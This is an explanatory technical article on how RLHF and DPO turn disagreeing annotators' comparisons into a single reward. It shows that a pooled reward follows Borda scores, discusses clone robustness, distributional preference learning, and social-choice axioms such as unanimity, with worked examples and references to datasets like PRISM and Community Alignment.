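# Learning from people who disagree: personalised and aggregated rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

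## How RLHF turns human comparisons into a reward, and where disagreement enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. After its first training, on large amounts of text, a language model predicts likely continuations, but a likely continuation may not be a helpful answer. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many of these comparisons, fit a function that gives high scores to the kinds of answers people picked, and then train the model to produce high-scoring answers.

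InstructGPT is a well-known early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it at OpenAI with about 40 contractors and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors' comparisons improved the model so much that evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The team acknowledged that it had captured the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

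Annotators are the people whose comparisons are used in training. Users are the people the finished model serves, and they may never have compared any responses. The fitted score represents a shared preference if all annotators want the same thing from a model, but if they want different things, it is some kind of compromise between them. In the usual procedure, nobody has chosen how that compromise weighs their preferences.

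### From a comparison to a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out the standard pipeline in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which developers have already tuned on examples of good answers. This model generates two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and an annotator marks one as better. The preferred response is written $y_w$ and the other $y_l$.

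To get from such marks to a score, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a reward $r(x,y)$ for every response and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{b}} = \sigma(a - b), \qquad \text{with } a = r(x,y_1) \text{ and } b = r(x,y_2),$$

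where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons fix a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. (This is harmless with one reward. It becomes awkward when someone wants to add up the rewards of different people.)

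The reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a copy of the reference network with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Developers choose its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the logistic loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

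Next comes the language model itself, in this setting called a policy, $\pi$. Developers train it to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it saw in training. This problem has an exact solution:

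$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them exponentially towards high reward. With a small $\beta$ the tilt is steep. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 between two responses multiplies the odds between them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. (Some papers define $\beta$ the other way up, so that a large value means a steep tilt.)

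Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. It solves the last equation for the reward and substitutes the result into the logistic loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels because the loss depends only on differences in reward. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, but DPO still relies on the assumption that a single reward underlies all the choices.

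### Why annotators give conflicting labels

Some conflict is random error, because people misread, get tired, or find two answers too close to separate. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent people are with themselves. Its 530 participants each talked with four models side by side, then rated every conversation on a 0–100 slider and, within minutes, also ranked the four. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, where chance would give 25%. Some of the mismatch comes from the difference between rating and ranking rather than from carelessness, but a method that predicted individual choices perfectly would still be predicting a fair amount of random error.

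Other disagreements arise because people interpret the task differently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, hired labelers agreed with one another on about 72% of comparisons; random clicking would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion most likely settled what a good summary was supposed to do, although the researchers may just have persuaded each other to give the same answers. Taking the most common label from three labelers helped less, raising agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

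The remaining conflicts come from differing values, in a broad sense that includes taste. Two people can read a prompt the same way, judge carefully, and still want different answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Leaving out cases where the annotators only leaned slightly one way or the other, it found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Samples of these conflicts were then sorted by cause, with several causes allowed per case. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of them respectively, formatting in 20% and 32%, outright errors in a response in 14% and 24%, and an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%. One such prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, and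 the other showed a command line and waited for input. In MultiPref, annotators also split over refusals, for example on whether the model should explain ways to discipline a pet physically.

Most of this disagreement is about taste in style, and only a small part looks like a clash of moral views. This sorting is rough. Three of the researchers labelled the causes independently and agreed only moderately (a kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, most of the disagreement does not look like mistakes, and there is some evidence that what people want is stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from two years earlier, 92% still endorsed them. That figure is probably a little high, because people may be inclined to agree with their own words.

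The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More labels average out random error, and clearer instructions or a model that asks what the user meant can deal with differing readings, but none of these helps when people want different things.

### Why the standard loss treats all of it as noise

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and 70 choose A. If the reward model can give A and B any scores, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.7$, a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

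Three different populations could have produced those votes. In the first, all 100 people mildly prefer A, but each has a 30% chance of clicking B. In the second, the prompt is ambiguous, and 30 people read it in the sense that B answers. In the third, 70 people want frank advice and 30 want tactful advice, and each would make the same choice every time. The logistic loss depends on the prompt, the winner and the loser but not on who chose, so all three populations give the same total loss and the same fitted reward gap. The annotator's identity is an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Without that context, the formula can model the 30 votes for B only as random deviations from a reward that everyone shares.

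*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noisy observations of a common truth. Policy training then amplifies the reward gap between A and B. If the reference model gives them equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.85 makes A about 4,800 times as likely as B. This is good for the first population, where everyone is better off with A, but in the last population, 30 people in 100 almost never get the answer they want.

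Many developers discard the split even earlier. Halpern and colleagues note that prominent systems reduce several labels on a pair to a majority vote before fitting a reward model, which turns a 70 to 30 split into 100 to 0. Keeping every label helped less than expected in *Diverging Preferences*, where Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with majority votes and with every label, then tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each collection. An evenly divided pair should get a reward gap near zero, but even the models trained on every label gave divided pairs gaps much like those of pairs on which annotators agreed. A reward model has to predict the split on a new pair from the text alone, and these models mostly failed to.

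### Two datasets that keep annotators apart

To study disagreement between people, researchers need to know who gave each label. Many public datasets omit that information, but PRISM and Community Alignment include it under pseudonymous identifiers. Both also asked annotators for their own opinions instead of giving them a rubric.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, living in five countries |
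| Collected | late 2023 | spring and autumn 2025 |
| Form of judgement | slider score for each response | best of four responses |
| Sets of responses judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median per annotator | 19 sets, 6 conversations | 67 sets, 26 conversations |
| Annotators per prompt | one | at least ten on 2,582 prompts |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had each participant fill in a survey about their background and values, then hold about six conversations with language models, some deliberately about values or controversial subjects. In the first turn, up to four of 21 models answered, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at a time. The sample is broad by the field's standards, but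 it leans White, Western and educated, and everyone speaks English.

Nearly all participants thought it important that a model be factual, fluent and helpful (averages of 86 to 89 on a 100-point scale), but they disagreed about whether it should reflect their values. The average for that question was 54, and the answers spread widely in both directions. Kirk and colleagues also examined how well a single model could serve everyone. In the US sample, the most popular of the 21 models would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others chosen at random. That figure reflects more than disagreement, since participants wrote their own prompts and a model can be good on one subject and poor on another. But preferences also differed within clusters of near-identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?".

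The Community Alignment dataset (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) addresses this confusion by giving many people the same prompts and responses. Its annotators were recruited in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It also holds much more data per person. Each choice among four responses implies three pairwise preferences, and the median annotator supplies about 200 of these pairs.

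The often-quoted figure of 15,000 participants comes from a separate survey in the same paper, which is better evidence of how much people disagree. The polling firm YouGov drew a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech, with four responses to each: a language model's default answer, one answer leaning towards each end of a value dimension, and a balanced one. The dimensions of most interest were traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression. The default was the most common choice in the United States, at 61%, but made up only 35% of choices in India. Among the other choices, people in every country spread across all four combinations of values, and the overall distributions were similar between countries, so nationality was a poor guide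 to what a given person wanted.

The responses varied much less than the people did. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all the English answers were secular and self-expressive. When a model generated four answers in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. An annotator who prefers a traditional answer can't show it by choosing among four secular ones, so a dataset can make people look more alike than they are. Asking the model for several responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%, and most responses in the Community Alignment dataset were generated this way.

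Using more varied responses affects what training can pick up. In one test, GPT-4o stood in for annotators who always favour traditional answers, and the team trained a small Llama model on its choices with DPO. The model beat its untrained version on that criterion 56% of the time when trained on PRISM's original responses, and 81% when trained on the more varied ones. But the design creates some of the conflict in Community Alignment, so the rate of conflict there is a poor guide to how often people would disagree over ordinary chatbot answers. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country preference dataset, also criticises PRISM for lacking diversity of values.

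### What to do with the labels

The simplest approach is to pool the labels and fit one reward to everyone's comparisons, which produces a compromise when annotators disagree. In an idealised case, this reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative, averaged over annotators.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, instead assume that each of $N$ annotators has their own reward $r_i$. One can then try to learn a reward for each annotator, or for each cluster of annotators with similar preferences. Pooling everyone's judgements biases the result against people with unusual preferences, but a reward fitted to one person's 19 judgements is mostly noise. Park and colleagues therefore use the same learned features for everyone and fit only a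 few numbers per person. So far the gains on real people look small. Kirk and colleagues found a marginal benefit over pooled training in *PRISM-X*, and Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found no reliable benefit on either dataset.

When one model has to serve everybody, someone also has to choose how to combine the separate rewards. This rule, called a welfare function, turns many people's rewards into one number, such as their average or the reward of the worst-off person. Stating the rule lets people see the compromise and argue about it, but it also gives annotators who understand the rule a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

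## What a single reward trained on everyone's labels computes

In an idealised case, we can work out exactly how a pooled reward (one fitted to everyone's comparisons) compromises between people who disagree.

Suppose a prompt asks for comments on a short story, and there are three responses: A is frank criticism, B is criticism softened with encouragement, and C is praise. Of the people who might label them, 60% rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. Everyone labels according to their ranking, without mistakes. A developer collects a large and equal number of comparisons for each pair, drawing a new annotator from this population each time. A beats B in 60% of their comparisons and C in 60% of theirs, and B always beats C.

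Most people prefer A to B and A to C, but the pooled reward ranks B highest. With A's score set to zero, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, policy training makes B about 21 times as likely as A.

### The fitted rewards follow the Borda score

A response's Borda score is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century. Under that rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it.

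| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The last two columns put the responses in the same order. A theorem guarantees that they always will if the developer knows the true share of people who prefer each response in every pair, and if the reward model can give each response any score.

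To prove it, write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let there be $m$ responses. With every pair compared equally often, the logistic loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero. Each rival $z$ contributes two terms that contain $r(y)$, one for the comparisons $y$ wins and one for those it loses, and their derivatives add up to $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$. Setting the total to zero gives

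$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = (m-1)\,\text{Borda}(y).$$

So the fitted model reproduces the average win rate of every response. Now add ½ to both sides. Since $\sigma(0) = ½$, this amounts to including a comparison of $y$ with itself, and the left side becomes $f(r(y))$, where

$$f(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(t - r(z)\big)$$

is the same function for every response. Each term of $f$ increases with $t$, so $f$ does too. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse. That completes the proof.

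The fitted rewards can match each response's average win rate and still get every pair wrong. In the example, they imply that A beats B 42% of the time, A beats C 78% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. Each figure is off by about 18 points, but the two errors for each response cancel. No single reward could do better on all three pairs, because under the Bradley–Terry model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C even more often than it beats B.

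If a response never loses a comparison, raising its reward always lowers the training loss, so no finite reward minimises it. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, which adds $\lambda t$ to $f(t)$. The function still increases, so the ordering stays the same. The theorem also holds if some responses are compared more often than others, as long as the Borda score weights rivals by the same frequencies. In RLHF, a response's score therefore depends on how it fares against typical answers from the model that generated the candidates.

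Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament, and several statisticians later rediscovered it. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the one above. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF and proved it for any kind of hidden context, so the conflict can come from different annotators, one annotator's changing moods, or two sets of labelling instructions.

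### Why the position of C decides between A and B

Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and get the higher reward. Adding C reverses that order, even though everyone ranks C below B. One of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a good voting rule is that the choice between two options should not depend on a third, and Borda's rule breaks this condition.

Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that the condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from taking any account of how strongly people feel. He weakens it just enough to allow a rule to consider intensity, and shows that Borda's rule is then the only one that also meets several other standard requirements. Rankings can carry some information about intensity. In the example, the majority ranks B directly below A, while the minority ranks B above A with C in between, which suggests that the minority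 would mind getting A more than the majority would mind getting B.

But it is only a hint. Suppose each person's utilities run from 0 for their worst response to 10 for their best, and change one number, the utility that the majority gets from B:

| | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B, if the majority likes it nearly as much as A | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |
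| B, if the majority barely likes it | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

If everyone always picks the response with the higher utility, they make the same choices in both cases. The comparisons, Borda scores and fitted rewards are therefore identical, even though B has the higher average utility in one case and A in the other. No method can tell the cases apart from these comparisons alone. The pooled reward ranks B first in both, which is a good choice if the majority's second choice is a close second, and a poor one otherwise.

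### Percentiles in place of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that makes the difference from average utility easier to see. For each person, replace the utility of a response by its percentile, the fraction of the other responses that this person likes less. The Borda score is the average of these percentiles over people:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(y))\big],$$

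where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $F_i$ turns it into a percentile. For the majority, A is at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. For the minority, B is at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B's score is then $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$, as before. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare each response with itself and count that as half a win, which shifts the scores but leaves their order alone.)

At the extremes, large differences in utility make only small differences in percentile. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, a response one standard deviation above average is at the 84th percentile, and one three standard deviations above is at about the 99.9th. The first standard deviation adds 34 points and the next two add only 16, so a response that matters enormously to someone counts for little more than one they like a lot.

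Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful, and some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of customers lose 1 point of utility from an answer that mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points because the grant decides whether they can afford college. Mentioning it raises average utility by $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ points. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without it, so the pooled reward scores that answer $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher, and training makes the chatbot less likely to mention the grant.

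With only two responses, a percentile can only be 0 or 1, so it doesn't measure how strong a preference is. The low-income students could gain 200 points instead of 20 and the data would look the same. Extra responses help only if they fall between those two.

This flattening isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and limiting the weight of any one person's feelings is a reasonable protection. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with passionate supporters and opponents, and mention the usual complaint that the broadly acceptable response is often bland. In the Pell Grant case, though, catering to the minority would do the majority only trivial harm, so limiting the minority's influence offers little protection.

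### When the pooled reward does follow average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give conditions under which these worries go away. Each person's utility can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation, $u_i(y) = \bar u(y) + \varepsilon_i(y)$. They prove that the pooled reward ranks responses by average utility if the deviations are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, which must also meet a mild technical condition that rules out odd shapes. If A has a higher average than B, A's utilities then follow B's distribution shifted upwards, so A beats B more than half the time and does at least as well as B against any third response, which gives A the higher Borda score.

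Random error fits this description fairly well, because a tired annotator is about as likely to misjudge one response as another, and the mistakes are unrelated. Differences in taste fit it badly. Their deviations differ in size between responses. In the short-story example, A's utility is 4 points above its average for the majority and 6 below for the minority, while B's stays within a point of its average for everyone if the majority likes it nearly as much as A. The deviations are also not independent, since someone who dislikes blunt criticism will dislike it in every response that contains it. The condition therefore holds mostly when annotators want the same thing, in which case pooling their labels is not a problem.

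Even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair, the pooled reward can fail to rank the response with the highest average first, as another construction by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Response X has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response Y has a utility of 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who likes X, and 1 for the rest. Response Z has a utility of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the response with the higher average in all three pairs. But X wins 60% of the time against each rival, for a Borda score of 0.6, while Y wins 40% against X and 90% against Z, for a score of 0.65. The pooled reward therefore ranks Y first because so many people prefer it to Z, even though they prefer it by only one point of utility.

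### If developers take a majority vote first

If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, and have enough labels, then in the data A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting a reward to such data gives Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the order changes to A, B, C.

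Under Copeland's rule, a 51 to 49 split counts the same as unanimity, so the rule is even less sensitive to the intensity of preferences than Borda's. However, a response like C is less likely to affect whether A or B ranks higher. Neither rule is safer in general. In the short-story example, the majority vote picks the response with the higher average utility if the majority barely likes B, but not if it likes B nearly as much as A.

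In practice each pair gets only a few labels, and the result lies between the two rules. With three labels per pair, A wins the vote against B about 65% of the time, and does equally well against C. A's average is then 0.65 and B's is 0.68, so B still comes first. With five labels, A wins about 68% of its votes and B's average drops to 0.66, so A comes first. A developer who moves from three labels to five to reduce noise would also change which response the model learns to give, probably without noticing.

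Separating learning from aggregation lets a developer choose the aggregation rule deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model to predict what share of people prefer one response to another, then apply a rule to the predicted shares. Adding up each response's shares gives Borda's rule, and counting the majorities it wins gives Copeland's. The developer could then switch rules without retraining the model. Some rules can't be applied this way, such as choosing the response that most people rank first, because different sets of rankings can produce the same shares.

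### Paraphrases can change the winner

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with, and language models tend to give the same few answers in many different wordings. Suppose the short-story data contain four paraphrases of B. People have no real preference among them, so each wins half its comparisons with the other three. Each also wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its score is the average of 0.4, 1.0 and three 0.5s, which is 0.58. A still wins 60% of its comparisons with every other response, so its score stays at 0.6 and it now ranks first.

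B's score is 0.63 with two versions of B, ties with A's at 0.60 with three, and falls towards 0.5 as more are added, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that duplicating a losing response can also change which response ranks first. In its example, a population of three groups gives responses a, b and c Borda scores of about 0.54, 0.50 and 0.45. Adding an exact copy of c, the last-placed response, raises b to 0.55 and lowers a to 0.51, because b does well against c, a does badly, and the copy makes comparisons with c count twice.

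Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find. Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response $y$ a weight $w(y)$ and minimise

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

To set the weights, the method represents each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. If responses sit at three corners of a square, the middle one has a weight of 0.25 and the outer two have 0.375 each. A fourth response placed beside one of the outer two takes most of its weight, and the pair together have a weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 that the single response had. The other two weights barely change.

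The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted win rate. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the four paraphrases of B share one third. Counting a response against itself as half a win, each paraphrase scores 0.63 and A scores 0.57. These are the scores B and A would get without the paraphrases, and they put B back in first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, in general, if every annotator's utility changes only gradually with distance, adding a sufficiently close copy of a response changes the fitted rewards by an arbitrarily small amount.

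Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on text. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of annotator who cared about these topics to different degrees. Under the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art had the highest once near-copies were added. Under the weighted loss, adding the near-copies hardly changed the averages. The experiment used one prompt and was built to show the problem, and they say it doesn't show how often near-copies matter in real datasets.

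The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as close. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the numerical representation of the text, the measure of distance, and the space of possible responses over which the weights are computed. Two pieces of medical advice that differ by the word "not" may be close in a representation that mostly captures topic, and the method would then treat opposite answers as near-duplicates. An outlandish response far from all the others would get a large weight, so wins against it would count for a lot. The reweighting stops the outcome from depending on how often a model repeated itself, but the developer's choice of distance now has a similar influence.

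### Predicting a spread of utilities

A pooled reward can score a response that half the population loves and half hates the same as one that everybody finds mediocre. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to tell them apart. It uses the same anonymous comparisons but predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, meant to reflect how much utility varies with the hidden context.

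In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, which describe a bell curve. Training treats each comparison as if the annotator drew a utility for each response from its curve and chose the higher. The loss for a comparison in which $y_w$ beat $y_l$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_w)-\mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{s(y_w)^2+s(y_l)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. With a gap of 1 between the means, the better response wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, and only 64% if both are 2. Another version drops the bell curve and predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utility values.

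A response's win rates against different rivals reflect its spread. In the short-story example, B always beats C, so the spreads of both must be small compared with the gap between them. A wins 60% of the time against each, even though B is better than C, which is possible only if A's spread is wide. Giving A a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, and giving B and C means of 0 and −0.01 with tiny standard deviations, reproduces all three observed shares to within half a percentage point. The single reward was off by 18 points on each.

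This solution also gives A the highest mean, whereas the pooled reward ranked B first. The comparisons don't establish that A has the higher average utility, because they fit both cases in the table of utilities above. The better fit comes from an extra assumption that utilities follow bell curves and that a person's utility for one response is independent of their utility for another. That assumption doesn't hold for people with consistent tastes.

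The predicted spreads also give a measure of how much hidden context there is in a dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}.$$

This is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses. The rest comes from hidden context. The share is 1 if every spread is zero. It is about 0.04 for the numbers given for A, B and C, because nearly all the variation comes from differences in how people feel about A.

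Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A model trained on the combined data isn't given the instruction that applied to each pair, so the instruction is hidden context. The bell-curve version gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 on the two combined. The version with ten values gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. As expected, both versions gave their lowest values on the combined data.

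Siththaranjan and colleagues partly created the conflict in this test by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. They did this because the original prompts revealed which instruction people had been given, since people trying to provoke harmful answers ask different questions from people who want help. The test therefore shows that the measure detects a large conflict between two known objectives, but subtler differences between people may be harder to detect. A score of 0.53 indicated mixed objectives in one version of the method and a single objective in the other, so a developer would need a comparable dataset without the conflict to interpret a given score.

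Developers can also use the predicted spread in training. Scoring each response near the bottom of its range, instead of at its mean, steers the model away from responses that some people would strongly dislike.

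## When a learned reward overrides a unanimous or majority preference

The Borda theorem applies to a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. Real reward models also have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they compute every score from features of the text, using the same parameters for all responses. Adjusting a parameter to raise one score therefore moves other scores too. As a result, the model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

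### Unanimity and majority consistency

A learned reward can fail two standards from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Unanimity, also known as Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers response $y$ to response $z$, then $y$ gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency is more demanding. If the responses can be ordered so that a majority prefers each one to every response below it, and the reward model can produce that order, then the learned reward must rank them that way.

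An unrestricted reward, which can score each response independently, respects unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers $y$ to $z$. Anyone who prefers $z$ to some third response must also prefer $y$ to it, so $y$ does at least as well as $z$ against every other response, and it also beats $z$. So $y$ has a higher Borda score and therefore a higher reward.

But the unrestricted reward fails majority consistency. In the short-story example, the majority order is A, B, C, yet the pooled reward puts B first. The penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model doesn't fix this kind of problem. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) proves that Borda's rule still violates key standards from voting theory when such a penalty is added.

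### How disputed comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one

A reward model with shared parameters can override even a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards of the form $r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ is a list of learned weights. A developer gets a reward like this by freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator's preferences also have this form, with personal weights, so the model could match any one annotator perfectly. They call this setting linear social choice.

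The theorem covers any rule that picks $\theta$ by minimising a convex loss on the annotators' comparisons, under mild conditions that the logistic loss and other common choices meet. For every such loss, there are responses and annotators for which the fitted reward violates both unanimity and majority consistency, even if every annotator has compared every pair.

A small example, adapted from their proof, shows the mechanism. Several answers to a factual question differ in length and accuracy, both measured relative to a short answer that contains a mistake. Utility is accuracy plus length for 60% of annotators, and accuracy minus twice the length for the other 40%.

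| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.14 |

Suppose annotators compare only the first three answers, each pair equally often, and always pick the one with the higher utility. The majority ranks them long, medium, short, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Since the medium answer is in the middle of both rankings, the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, 0.27 apart. Going from short to medium adds one unit of length and one of accuracy, while going from medium to long adds only one unit of length. Each step adds 0.27 to the reward, so length gets a weight of 0.27 and accuracy gets a weight of zero, although every annotator values accuracy.

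The developer then scores a corrected, slightly shorter version of the short answer. Everyone prefers it to the original, but its reward is lower. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, policy training would make the original about four times as likely as the corrected version.

Asking annotators to compare the two short answers would help, since they would all choose the corrected one. But the reward model ranks the two answers correctly only if there are at least about 2% as many of these comparisons as there are for each disputed pair. A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, and a particular kind of unanimous comparison can easily fall below that threshold.

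Disputed pairs have this influence because their votes pull in both directions. With a 60–40 split, the loss for a pair is lowest at a reward gap of about 0.41 and rises on either side, which limits how large the weights can become. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this limit to a budget that the best fit allocates mostly to differences that are common in the data or large in the feature space. They show that a fixed budget can cause the failure even with a single annotator. In their example, the annotator cares mainly about one feature, but the responses differ greatly only in another. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on that other feature and reverses the order of two nearly identical responses.

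In their proof, Ge and colleagues start with three responses that have the same features as the long, medium and short answers, and add a near-copy of each. The copy of the short answer differs from it very slightly, in a direction that everyone likes. Such a small difference in features can produce only a small gap in reward, so getting that pair right hardly lowers the loss. The copies also turn each disputed comparison into four. If the difference is small enough, the best fit gets the unanimous pair wrong. The proof doesn't rely on unanimous comparisons being rare.

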